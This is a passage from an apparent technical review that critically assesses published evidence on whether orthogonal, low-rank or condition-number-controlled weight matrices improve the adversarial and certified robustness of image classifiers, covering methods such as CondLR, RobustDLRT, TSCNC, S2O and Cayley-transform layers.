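With clean training, the orthogonal layer offers no protection against AutoAttack, which finds an adversarial example for every image. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by directly reducing the difference between the correct score and the highest other score, reduces accuracy to less than 1%. Under PGD, however, the layer appears to beat adversarial training by 30 points while keeping almost all of its clean accuracy. Running PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem, because accuracy was still 78.85% after fifty steps.

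PGD probably failed because the scores are so large. If the features of an image match the column for its class exactly, the correct score is $s^2 = 100$, and the others are 0 because the columns are perpendicular. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, converts these scores into probabilities, and each wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The gradient of the loss is proportional to these probabilities, and standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot reliably handle numbers that small, so PGD has almost no gradient to follow. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids the problem because it uses the difference between two scores, which does not flatten out in this way. The model whose scores Croce and Hein had to rescale before PGD worked had the same weakness.

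Xu and colleagues present the clean-trained version as an acceptable temporary defence where accuracy or the amount of computation matters more. It offers no measurable protection at these budgets against an attacker with a good loss function. The result shows that a flat spectrum in the final layer is not enough, but it is not evidence about networks that are orthogonal throughout, because all the earlier layers were unconstrained.

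With adversarial training, the orthogonal layer gains 1.2 points over PGD adversarial training under $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack and almost nothing under the $\ell_2$ attacks. The gain may not come from orthogonality, because the two methods also use different losses. Xu and colleagues minimise the distance to a fixed class vector on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Varying only the length $s$ between 7 and 13 keeps the singular values equal, but the AutoAttack score ranged from 40.06% to 44.15%. The main comparison uses the highest-scoring setting.

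Comparing the orthogonal layer with MMC, a fixed final layer from Pang and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the choice of class vectors. MMC spreads these vectors as far apart as possible, with angles slightly larger than right angles between them. Its published AutoAttack score is 43.48%, compared with 43.64% for the orthogonal layer under one of that layer's adversarial training settings. This comparison still does not test the effect of equal singular values, because the non-zero singular values of an ideal MMC layer are also equal.

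### Flattening the full operator of a convolution

Parseval networks and Singh and colleagues' penalty act on the reshaped kernel. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead penalise the full linear operator, without building its matrix. For a convolution that moves one position at a time, the operator has orthonormal rows when the kernel's overlap with an unshifted copy of itself is the identity matrix across channels and its overlap with every shifted copy is zero. The two-weight kernel $[1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2]$ meets the first condition, so a penalty on the reshaped kernel would be zero. But its overlap with a copy shifted by one position is 1/2, which violates the second condition, so Wang and colleagues' penalty is not zero.

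The full-operator penalty flattened the spectrum as intended. In one layer of an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, almost all the singular values of the full operator stayed at 1. They fell off rapidly in the unpenalised network and more slowly in a network with a penalty on the reshaped kernel. Accuracy on clean images rose from 75.3% without a penalty to 76.5% with the reshaped-kernel penalty and 78.1% with the full-operator penalty.

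Wang and colleagues tested robustness much less thoroughly. They used a black-box attack that changes pixels and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. To succeed on 90% of the images, the attack took 27,000 queries and 19 seconds against the ordinary network, and 46,000 queries and 137 seconds against the penalised one. After the full 10,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.5% for the ordinary network and 5.5% for the penalised one.

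Both networks were almost completely vulnerable, and the penalty mainly made the search slower. Wang and colleagues measure effort in queries and seconds, which cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a given distance. An attack guided by a network's confidence can also take longer when the network's probabilities are more extreme, even if adversarial examples are just as close. They did not attack the network trained with the reshaped-kernel penalty, so the experiment does not show whether flattening the full operator gives more robustness than flattening the kernel. Their penalty also did not make the whole network 1-Lipschitz, because it left the residual connections unchanged.

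*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) proves that training with an orthogonality penalty brings convolutional layers close to orthogonal in most cases. Its experiments, which treat orthogonality as a means to robustness, show that adjusting the penalty's strength trades accuracy against orthogonality. In *Convolutional Normalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) replace the penalty with a normalisation step in the Fourier domain and report better robustness than the penalty methods.

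ConvNorm has no penalty strength to tune, but it equalises singular values less than its motivation suggests. It normalises each output channel separately, so that the operator producing that channel has singular values of 1. Different channels can still overlap. If two channels compute the same thing, each is normalised, but the layer containing both has singular values of $\sqrt2$ and 0. ConvNorm then applies a further learned convolution to each channel, which can make the spectrum uneven again. Any robustness it provides is therefore better evidence that controlling a layer's scale helps than that making its singular values equal does.

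### Decorrelation combined with adversarial training

Some defences called "orthogonal" do not concern singular values. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Orthogonal Diversity*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2020) give a network several final layers and train the layers' weight matrices to be orthogonal to one another when each is written as a single vector. The matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) meet this condition, although each has singular values of 1 and 0. Fang and colleagues say that their method differs in kind from making each weight matrix orthogonal.

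*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a penalty on correlations between weights. It treats the weights as random variables, with small random perturbations around their trained values, and derives an upper bound on the error under attack that depends on the correlations between those perturbations. The paper distinguishes these correlations from orthogonality, which concerns the trained weights themselves.

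In practice, they estimate the correlations from the activations that enter the last layer. They compute the covariance matrix of these activations, invert it, rescale the inverse so that its diagonal entries are 1, and penalise the sum of its squared entries. This favours uncorrelated activations, which are partly linked to orthogonal weights. If a linear layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, its outputs are uncorrelated exactly when the rows of its weight matrix are orthogonal, but the rows may have different lengths. For example, with such inputs, the weight matrix diag(1, 0.1) produces uncorrelated outputs but has a condition number of 10.

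The theory behind S2O even contains a term that favours unequal singular values. The bound that Jin and colleagues build on, from Xiao and colleagues, grows with

$$\prod_{l}\sigma_{\max}(W_l)^2\;\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\sigma_{\max}(W_l)^2},$$

where $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of layer $l$. For a layer with 64 singular values all equal to 1, the fraction is 64. If one value is 1 and the others are 0.1, it is 1.63. At a fixed spectral norm, this term is therefore largest when the spectrum is flat, whereas the bound of Jia and colleagues is smallest when every spectrum is flat. The bound also shrinks as the margin grows, and equal singular values may allow larger margins, so the term alone does not settle which spectrum is better. But it shows that the preference for equality depends on which upper bound one chooses to minimise.

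Jin and colleagues tested S2O under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. TRADES, one of their baselines, is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. The table's figures are percentages.

| Data and network | Baseline | AutoAttack without S2O | AutoAttack with S2O |
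|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual network | Adversarial training | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES and AWP | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | TRADES and AWP | 28.5 | 29.9 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, small transformer (DeiT-S) | Adversarial training | 60.2 | 63.6 |

Most of the gains are between one and two points, and one is slightly negative. The strength of the penalty matters about as much as its presence. With the 18-layer network, a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the 48.3% AutoAttack accuracy in the table. A weight of 0.3 gives 46.5%, which is below the baseline, even though accuracy under 20-step PGD rises from 52.8% to 54.2%. The AutoAttack figures also come without a spread across training runs, so gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance.

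The results for S2O suggest that reducing the correlations between weight perturbations can help adversarial training a little, under a much stronger attack than Cisse and colleagues or Singh and colleagues used. This is at most indirect evidence for equal singular values. Jin and colleagues measured a fall in these correlations, which can happen without the singular values of the weights becoming more equal.

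## Attacks on compressed networks with equalised singular values

Compression can leave a network's weight matrices with very uneven singular values. Three methods are meant to reduce this unevenness and recover the robustness lost in compression. CondLR and RobustDLRT recover part of it, though the evidence comes mostly from one-step attacks. TSCNC gains up to eight points under AutoAttack, but its penalty shrinks the weights without evening out their singular values. None of the experiments varies the evenness of the singular values while holding the spectral norm fixed.

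### How compression spreads the singular values

An $n \times m$ low-rank layer $W = USV^\top$ with an $r \times r$ matrix $S$ has $r$ non-zero singular values and $r(n+m+r)$ parameters. For a 512 × 512 layer, $r = 115$ halves the number of parameters and $r = 49$ removes 80% of them.

Savostianova and colleagues tracked the condition numbers of four layers of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, as it trained on MNIST. The condition numbers stayed around ten under ordinary training. With 80% of the parameters removed, they rose to about a thousand under one low-rank method and to millions under two others. The researchers attribute this rise to the few remaining singular values growing very large to make up for the missing parameters.

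Small singular values can also disrupt training. The update equations for $U$ and $V$ contain the inverse of $SS^\top$, so a singular value of 0.001 enters as a factor of a million. A more even spectrum may therefore help a compressed network simply by letting it train properly, and a better-trained network will usually score higher under weak attacks as well.

Pruning can spread the singular values of a matrix that started out perfectly even. Both singular values of

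$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

are $\sqrt2$. Pruning the $-1$ leaves singular values of 1.62 and 0.62, a condition number of 2.6. Pruning the whole second row leaves $\sqrt2$ and 0. Feng and colleagues count such a matrix as infinitely ill-conditioned and blame zero rows and columns for the fragility of heavily pruned networks. Under the convention for low-rank matrices, which ignores zeros, the same matrix has a condition number of 1. A comparison of condition numbers between pruned and low-rank networks can therefore turn on the convention alone.

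### CondLR

CondLR, the method of Savostianova and colleagues, takes a gradient step on each of the three factors, restores the orthonormal columns of $U$ and $V$, and then clamps the singular values of $S$. It computes their root mean square $s$ and moves every value outside the band from $s-\varepsilon$ to $s+\varepsilon$ to the nearer edge, with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\tau s}{2+\tau}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{s+\varepsilon}{s-\varepsilon} = 1+\tau.$$

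The tolerance $\tau$ caps the condition number at $1+\tau$. For example, singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 have a root mean square of 1.32. With $\tau = 0.1$ they become 1.39, 1.26 and 1.26, and with $\tau = 0$ they all become 1.32.

In this example the clamp also cuts the largest singular value from 2 to 1.39. It can never raise the largest value, because the root mean square of a list is at most its largest entry. Each clamp therefore both evens out the spectrum and lowers the spectral norm, although later gradient steps can raise the norm again. For convolutional layers, CondLR works on the reshaped kernel, so the singular values of the full convolution operator may remain uneven.

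The table gives the published results in per cent. The first four columns of figures are for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, and the last is for LeNet5 on MNIST. All the attacks are FGSM. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 changes each value by about 1.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. "Scale 1" is a variant of CondLR that sets every singular value of $S$ to 1, and "plain low-rank" trains two factors without controlling the singular values.

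| Method | Parameters removed | Clean | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | MNIST, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 91.0 | 75.2 | 58.2 | 45.9 | 94.1 |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 89.6 | 74.5 | 58.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 |
| Projected SGD | 0% | 89.7 | 74.6 | 58.3 | 45.7 | 94.8 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.0 | 74.6 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 95.8 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 90.9 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 48.8 | 96.8 |
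| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 90.0 | 72.3 | 60.2 | 50.2 | 96.0 |
| CondLR, scale 1 | 50% | 91.4 | 73.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 95.9 |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 90.0 | 67.7 | 48.9 | 38.5 | 94.0 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.7 | 72.6 | 54.1 | 40.0 | 94.5 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.5 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 40.1 | 94.4 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 89.3 | 68.2 | 48.5 | 36.7 | 93.4 |
| CondLR, scale 1 | 80% | 90.7 | 71.8 | 52.9 | 38.6 | 94.0 |
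| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.1 | 64.2 | 42.7 | 29.9 | 91.9 |

At the same compression, CondLR with $\tau = 0.1$ beats plain low-rank training by about ten points on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 0.006. Two other low-rank methods that don't control the singular values do about as badly as plain low-rank training. Keeping the singular values within a band evidently recovers much of the accuracy that compression loses under this attack.

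The comparison with the ordinary network is less clear. At 80% compression, every version of CondLR is less accurate than the ordinary network under attack on CIFAR-10. At 50%, the versions with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.5$ are more accurate at a perturbation size of 0.006 but less accurate at 0.002. This reversal could be real, since one network can have fewer images very close to its decision boundary but more images a little further away. However, FGSM produces the same pattern when the loss stops rising partway along its single step. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required a many-step attack on these VGG16 networks.

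Savostianova and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on a wide residual network. The largest budget was 0.0016, less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. At that budget the ordinary network kept 74.4% accuracy and both versions of CondLR at 50% compression kept about 73.7%, so CondLR brought no gain. PGD left more images correctly classified than FGSM did for every network and at every budget. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM, so its steps were probably too small to use the full budget, and the test adds little to the FGSM figures.

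### Equal condition numbers, unequal accuracy

Cayley SGD and Projected SGD, the two uncompressed alternatives in the table, keep the columns of every weight matrix orthonormal throughout training, so all the singular values and the condition number equal 1. An ordinary gradient step would break this orthonormality. Cayley SGD preserves it by turning the step into an approximate rotation. Projected SGD restores orthonormality after the step with a QR decomposition, which replaces the columns with orthonormal ones that span the same space.

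Both methods impose equal singular values and a spectral norm of 1 on the reshaped kernels without changing the network's size, so they are the most direct test of the proposal in the CondLR experiments. They did almost nothing for accuracy under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, neither improved on ordinary training at a perturbation size of 0.006, and on MNIST the gain was less than one point.

The CIFAR-10 column for 0.006 contains six networks in which every layer that the method controls has a condition number of 1: the two uncompressed ones, and CondLR with $\tau = 0$ and with scale 1 at each level of compression. Their accuracy ranges from 38.6% to 45.7%. Rank accounts for part of the range, and scale may account for some of the rest. At each level of compression, the networks with $\tau = 0$ and with scale 1 differ only in whether training may choose the common singular value. Letting training choose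 it raises accuracy by 2.4 points at 50% compression and 1.4 at 80%. Savostianova and colleagues don't report what value training chose, so it is unclear whether the more accurate networks had larger or smaller spectral norms.

At 50% compression, exact equality ($\tau = 0$) also scores 5.9 points below $\tau = 0.1$ and 7.3 points below $\tau = 0.5$. The condition-number argument predicts the reverse. If all sixteen layers of VGG16 use their full tolerance, the product of their condition numbers can reach $1.1^{16} \approx 4.6$ for $\tau = 0.1$ and $1.5^{16} \approx 660$ for $\tau = 0.5$, yet $\tau = 0.5$, which has the worst bound, gives the highest accuracy. A little freedom in each layer may add up over sixteen layers and let the network suppress directions that don't help tell the classes apart. At 80% compression, however, $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$ tie, and $\tau = 0.5$ does worst.

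How much of this is chance? The paper gives one figure per setting, but an earlier version of the same experiment offers a rough check. In their preprint of June 2023, Savostianova and colleagues used a slightly different learning-rate schedule and reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 0.006:

| Method | Parameters removed | Preprint | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 46.4 | 45.9 |
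| Cayley SGD | 0% | 45.1 | 45.3 |
| Projected SGD | 0% | 41.2 | 45.7 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 52.1 | 48.8 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 37.6 | 40.1 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 80% | 37.9 | 36.7 |

Several entries changed by two to five points between the preprint and the published version, as much as CondLR's published advantage over ordinary training. The best tolerance at 50% compression changed from 0.1 to 0.5. In the preprint, Projected SGD scored 62.6% on MNIST and Cayley SGD scored 95.0%, although the two networks have identical singular values. In the published version they are 0.1 points apart. Projected SGD was also less accurate on clean images in the preprint, so it had probably trained badly. In both versions, orthonormal weights without compression don't beat ordinary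 training on CIFAR-10, and at 50% compression exactly equal singular values do worse than nearly equal ones.

### RobustDLRT

CondLR needs a fixed rank for every layer. Schotthöfer and colleagues replaced the clamp with a penalty, which lets the rank change during training, and called the result RobustDLRT. It builds on dynamical low-rank training (DLRT), which temporarily doubles the number of columns in $U$ and $V$, trains the enlarged $S$ for several steps, and then discards the smallest singular values. During those steps RobustDLRT adds $\beta$ times

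$$\mathcal R(S) = \|S^\top S - \alpha^2 I\|_F, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac1r\sum_{i=1}^r \sigma_i^2,$$

to the loss, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The eigenvalues of $S^\top S$ are the squared singular values, so $\mathcal R^2 = \sum_i(\sigma_i^2-\alpha^2)^2$. This is $r$ times the variance of the squared singular values. It is zero exactly when they are all equal, whatever their common value. A small $\mathcal R$ also limits the condition number:

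$$\kappa(S) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal R(S)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value. To see why, let $a$ and $b$ be the largest and smallest of the squared values. Their distances from the mean alone contribute at least $(a-b)^2/2$ to $\mathcal R^2$, so $a - b \le \sqrt2\,\mathcal R$. Then $\ln\kappa = \tfrac12\ln(a/b) \le (a-b)/(2b) \le \mathcal R/(\sqrt2\,b)$. The bound is close when the spectrum is nearly flat. For singular values of 1.05, 1 and 0.95 it gives 1.12, and the true condition number is 1.11. For 2, 1 and 0.5 it gives about 2,800 where the truth is 4.

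However, doubling $S$ quadruples $\mathcal R$, so shrinking the whole matrix also reduces the penalty. If the singular values are 2, 1 and 0.5, a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the penalty changes them to 1.68, 1.05 and 0.55, and the sum of their squares drops from 5.25 to 4.24. As with the clamp, a more even spectrum comes with a smaller spectral norm unless the rest of the loss counteracts the shrinkage.

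Schotthöfer and colleagues trained VGG16 on UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs showing 21 types of land use. The VGG16 layer whose condition number was 1.97 after ordinary training and 3.38 after low-rank training came from these experiments. Under the attack they call $\ell^2$-FGSM, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 54.96% for the ordinary network and 43.39% for the low-rank one. RobustDLRT raised accuracy to 53.30% with 96% of the parameters removed.

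This attack takes one step along the gradient, scaled so that the pixel value with the largest gradient moves by the full budget and the rest move proportionally less. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten training runs, for the ordinary network, the low-rank network and RobustDLRT, in that order. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

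| Data and network | Clean | FGSM, 0.05 | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG16 | 94.4 / 93.9 / 94.6 | 86.7 / 88.0 / 89.1 | 76.4 / 72.4 / 78.7 | 55.0 / 43.4 / 53.3 |
| UCM, VGG11 | 94.2 / 93.7 / 93.6 | 89.9 / 86.6 / 87.9 | 78.7 / 67.6 / 73.0 | 39.5 / 28.9 / 32.9 |
| UCM, ViT | 96.7 / 96.4 / 96.4 | 93.0 / 91.2 / 92.6 | 92.2 / 82.1 / 85.7 | 89.7 / 62.5 / 69.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89.8 / 89.2 / 89.5 | 76.2 / 74.1 / 76.0 | 63.8 / 59.6 / 62.1 | 35.0 / 28.7 / 32.8 |
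| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 88.3 / 88.1 / 88.0 | 75.9 / 72.0 / 76.0 | 64.2 / 55.8 / 63.8 | 31.8 / 21.6 / 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 95.4 / 95.4 / 94.7 | 79.9 / 79.5 / 82.0 | 63.7 / 61.6 / 69.3 | 32.1 / 30.3 / 38.1 |

At 0.3, the penalty adds 4 to 10 points to the low-rank network in every row. The spread across runs is small enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gain. RobustDLRT is still below the ordinary network in five of the six rows, by 20 points for the transformer on UCM.

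Schotthöfer and colleagues also used two five-step attacks. Jitter divides the scores by the largest absolute score before computing its loss, so large scores can't flatten its gradient. Mixup combines gradients from several darkened copies of the image. The next table lists the same three networks in the same order.

| Data and network | Jitter, 0.035 | Jitter, 0.045 | Mixup, 0.025 | Mixup, 0.1 | Mixup, 0.75 |
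|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG16 | 89.6 / 84.0 / 88.3 | 85.1 / 67.4 / 79.8 | 77.8 / 85.8 / 90.3 | 37.3 / 40.4 / 70.1 | 23.1 / 20.1 / 47.3 |
| UCM, VGG11 | 90.3 / 83.9 / 86.8 | 85.2 / 63.4 / 74.3 | 83.1 / 87.2 / 88.0 | 40.3 / 40.2 / 61.0 | 22.0 / 14.2 / 28.6 |
| UCM, ViT | 93.7 / 86.7 / 91.0 | 93.2 / 79.8 / 84.2 | 89.6 / 80.5 / 87.3 | 51.1 / 41.5 / 46.4 | 43.9 / 35.9 / 40.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 78.6 / 72.5 / 75.5 | 73.5 / 66.2 / 69.9 | 71.5 / 79.6 / 87.6 | 37.4 / 59.9 / 84.8 | 16.1 / 39.0 / 81.3 |
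| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 75.0 / 67.0 / 71.1 | 68.6 / 58.6 / 65.6 | 74.8 / 79.4 / 84.9 | 40.9 / 48.0 / 78.4 | 9.0 / 22.9 / 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 84.7 / 83.3 / 88.0 | 77.2 / 76.2 / 83.0 | 52.2 / 58.3 / 74.5 | 16.0 / 17.4 / 27.8 | 13.3 / 14.5 / 18.3 |

The Jitter results agree with the FGSM results. At 0.045 the penalty adds between 4 and 12 points, and RobustDLRT again scores below the ordinary network in every case except the transformer on CIFAR-10. Jitter provides better evidence than FGSM because it takes more steps and the size of the scores doesn't distort its results.

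The large gains under Mixup overstate the network's robustness. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, RobustDLRT scores 81.3% under Mixup at a budget of 0.75 but 32.8% under one-step FGSM at 0.3, with the same penalty strength. Both budgets limit the largest change to any pixel value, so every perturbation that FGSM found at 0.3 was also available to Mixup at 0.75. The true accuracy at 0.75 is therefore at most about 33%, and Mixup missed adversarial examples for roughly half of the images. Schotthöfer and colleagues suggest that controlling the condition number protects against the rescaled copies that Mixup uses, and leave the idea for later work. This would explain why Mixup fails, but the network would still be vulnerable to other attacks.

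The figures are also somewhat optimistic because the penalty strength was chosen separately for each attack, network and dataset, based on accuracy under that attack.

Schotthöfer and colleagues also list RobustDLRT alongside CondLR and the orthogonal methods. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, under the sign version of FGSM at 0.006, RobustDLRT reaches 54.2% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for CondLR with $\tau = 0.5$, 45.3% for Cayley and 45.7% for Projected SGD. But they copied the figures for the last three methods from earlier work, and their own networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. RobustDLRT leads their ordinary VGG16, which scores 53.7%, by 0.4 points. The ordinary VGG16 in the CondLR experiments scores 45.9%.

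In a transfer test, the compressed networks had to classify adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network. At a budget of 1, VGG16 on UCM classified 76.0% correctly without the penalty and 84.8% with it. At a budget of 0.1, the two accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. As in Singh and colleagues' black-box test, gradient masking can't explain the gain, but the high accuracy at so large a budget shows that the attack is weak.

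### The penalty without compression, and without orthonormal factors

Two smaller experiments come closer to testing whether the evenness of the spectrum itself matters. In one, Schotthöfer and colleagues applied the penalty $\mathcal R$ to the full weight matrices of an uncompressed VGG16 on UCM. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, at different penalty strengths.

| β | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | FGSM, 0.5 |
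|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 45.1 |
| 0.001 | 88.8 | 76.3 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| 0.01 | 88.2 | 72.7 | 48.9 | 38.6 |
| 0.05 | 90.5 | 80.6 | 59.3 | 46.6 |
| 0.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 55.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.2 | 82.0 | 65.2 | 53.3 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy under attack rises by 13 points at a budget of 0.3, and clean accuracy doesn't fall. (The main results give this ordinary network a clean accuracy of 94.4%, not 92.4%, with the same accuracy under attack, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) The gain is much larger than with Cayley or Projected SGD, and it can't come from repairing damage done by compression. But a weaker penalty of 0.01 lowers accuracy by six points, which is hard to explain if more even singular values simply help. The paper also doesn't give the spectral norms of these networks, which the penalty tends to lower.

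The other experiment uses LoRA, which also trains low-rank factors but doesn't keep $U$ and $V$ orthonormal, so a flat $S$ no longer guarantees a flat $W$. With the same penalty strength, LoRA reached 73.8% accuracy under FGSM at 0.1, and RobustDLRT reached 78.7%. LoRA was also less accurate on clean images, at 88.6% against 94.6%, and both networks kept 83% of their clean accuracy under the attack. The comparison therefore shows that LoRA trained less well, but it isn't evidence that a flat $W$ makes a network more robust.

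### TSCNC

Feng and colleagues worked on pruned networks and combined their method with adversarial training, so they could test it under much stronger attacks. TSCNC uses the gradient of the loss on adversarial examples to estimate how much removing each weight would change that loss. It removes the weights with the smallest estimated effect and trains the rest with TRADES and the logarithmic penalty on squared weights that Feng and colleagues call a condition number constraint. The penalty's strength is $\lambda = 0.001$, and the constant inside the logarithm is $10^{-4}$.

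The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. HYDRA and MAD are earlier methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness.

| Data and network | Weights removed | HYDRA | MAD | TSCNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 90% | 42.6 | 43.1 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 95% | 40.2 | 40.6 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 90% | 49.2 | 49.5 | 54.1 |
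| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 95% | 47.5 | 47.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 90% | 19.9 | 20.3 | 25.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 95% | 18.5 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 90% | 24.6 | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 95% | 21.3 | 21.6 | 25.8 |

On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, TSCNC leads by two to five points. An ablation on CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network suggests that most of the lead comes from the penalty. Without the penalty, TSCNC scores 49.9% at 90% pruning, 0.4 points above MAD, and 45.6% at 95% pruning, 1.9 points below MAD. With the penalty, it scores 54.1% and 53.5%. The penalty also helps against PGD and two other gradient attacks, adding about 2 to 4 points at 90% pruning and 5 to 7 at 95%.

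The ablation isolates the penalty well, but the penalty isn't a constraint on conditioning. Its gradient for a layer is

$$\frac{2\lambda\,W_l}{10^{-4}+\|W_l\|_F^2},$$

a multiple of the weight matrix itself. A step along it multiplies every singular value of the layer by the same factor and leaves the condition number exactly as it was. Any change in conditioning has to come indirectly, through the way smaller weights respond to the rest of the loss. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights in the same manner, and TSCNC uses that too, at a strength of 0.0005. At these settings the logarithmic penalty pulls harder than weight decay only in layers whose squared weights sum to less than 4.

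Feng and colleagues report lower condition numbers and higher accuracy for TSCNC than for HYDRA and MAD. But the methods also differ in which weights they keep and how large those weights are, so the lower condition number may be a by-product of these differences rather than the cause of the higher accuracy. An ablation that either rescaled each layer to the same spectral norm or replaced the penalty with stronger weight decay would have helped settle this.

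The claim that pruning with TSCNC makes a network more robust than leaving it unpruned is harder to assess. Feng and colleagues state that the wide residual network's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rises from 68.68% with no pruning to 72.76% at 90% pruning. In their main results, the same kind of network has 57.63% accuracy under PGD at 90% pruning. The higher figures come from a comparison that used PGD adversarial training instead of TRADES, but that change is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference. They give no AutoAttack figure for this comparison.

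## Certified robustness of networks with orthogonal layers

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the margin at an image gives a proven safe radius around it. Most of the networks with the highest certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026 use orthogonal layers, but orthogonality accounts for little of their lead. In the best-controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, the best orthogonal layer certifies only 0.2 percentage points more images than a layer with only a spectral-norm penalty. Training the same kind of network with synthetic images adds about eight points. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of orthogonality, because several layers that only cap the spectral norm become nearly orthogonal during training.

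### Reading a certificate

When the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply to 1, the safe radius is $M/\sqrt2$, where $M$ is the margin. Most papers report certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, about 0.141, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. An image counts as certified at this radius if the network classifies it correctly with a margin above 0.2. For radii of 72/255 and 108/255, the margin must exceed 0.4 and 0.6. The check takes one pass through the network and doesn't require a search for adversarial examples.

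A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is capped. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 is enough to eliminate it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

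The certificate is guaranteed only if the bound on the Lipschitz constant is correct. Many programs estimate a layer's spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above. They also describe a demonstration in which flaws in one certification program let it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although too many images had adversarial examples within that distance for the figure to be correct. Orthogonal layers don't need this estimate, but they must be constructed accurately. If each of twelve layers stretches inputs by 1% too much, the product of their spectral norms is 1.13 instead of 1.

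### The Cayley transform

To keep a layer orthogonal throughout training, Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, train a free matrix $B$ and compute the layer's weights from it. They first form $A = B - B^\top$, which satisfies $A^\top = -A$, and then

$$Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists. Since $x^\top A x = 0$ for every $x$, we have $x^\top(I+A)x = \|x\|^2$, so $I+A$ sends no non-zero vector to zero. To see that $Q$ is orthogonal, multiply it by its transpose:

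$$Q^\top Q = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1} = I.$$

The last step works because $I+A$ and $I-A$ give the same product in either order.

In two dimensions, $A$ has a single free number $t$, with $t$ in the top right corner and $-t$ in the bottom left. The formula gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+t^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1-t^2 & -2t \\ 2t & 1-t^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

a rotation by $2\arctan t$. Gradient descent can change $t$ freely, and both singular values stay at 1. The formula can't produce every orthogonal matrix. Its determinant is always 1, which rules out reflections such as diag(1, −1), and no finite $t$ gives a rotation by exactly 180 degrees.

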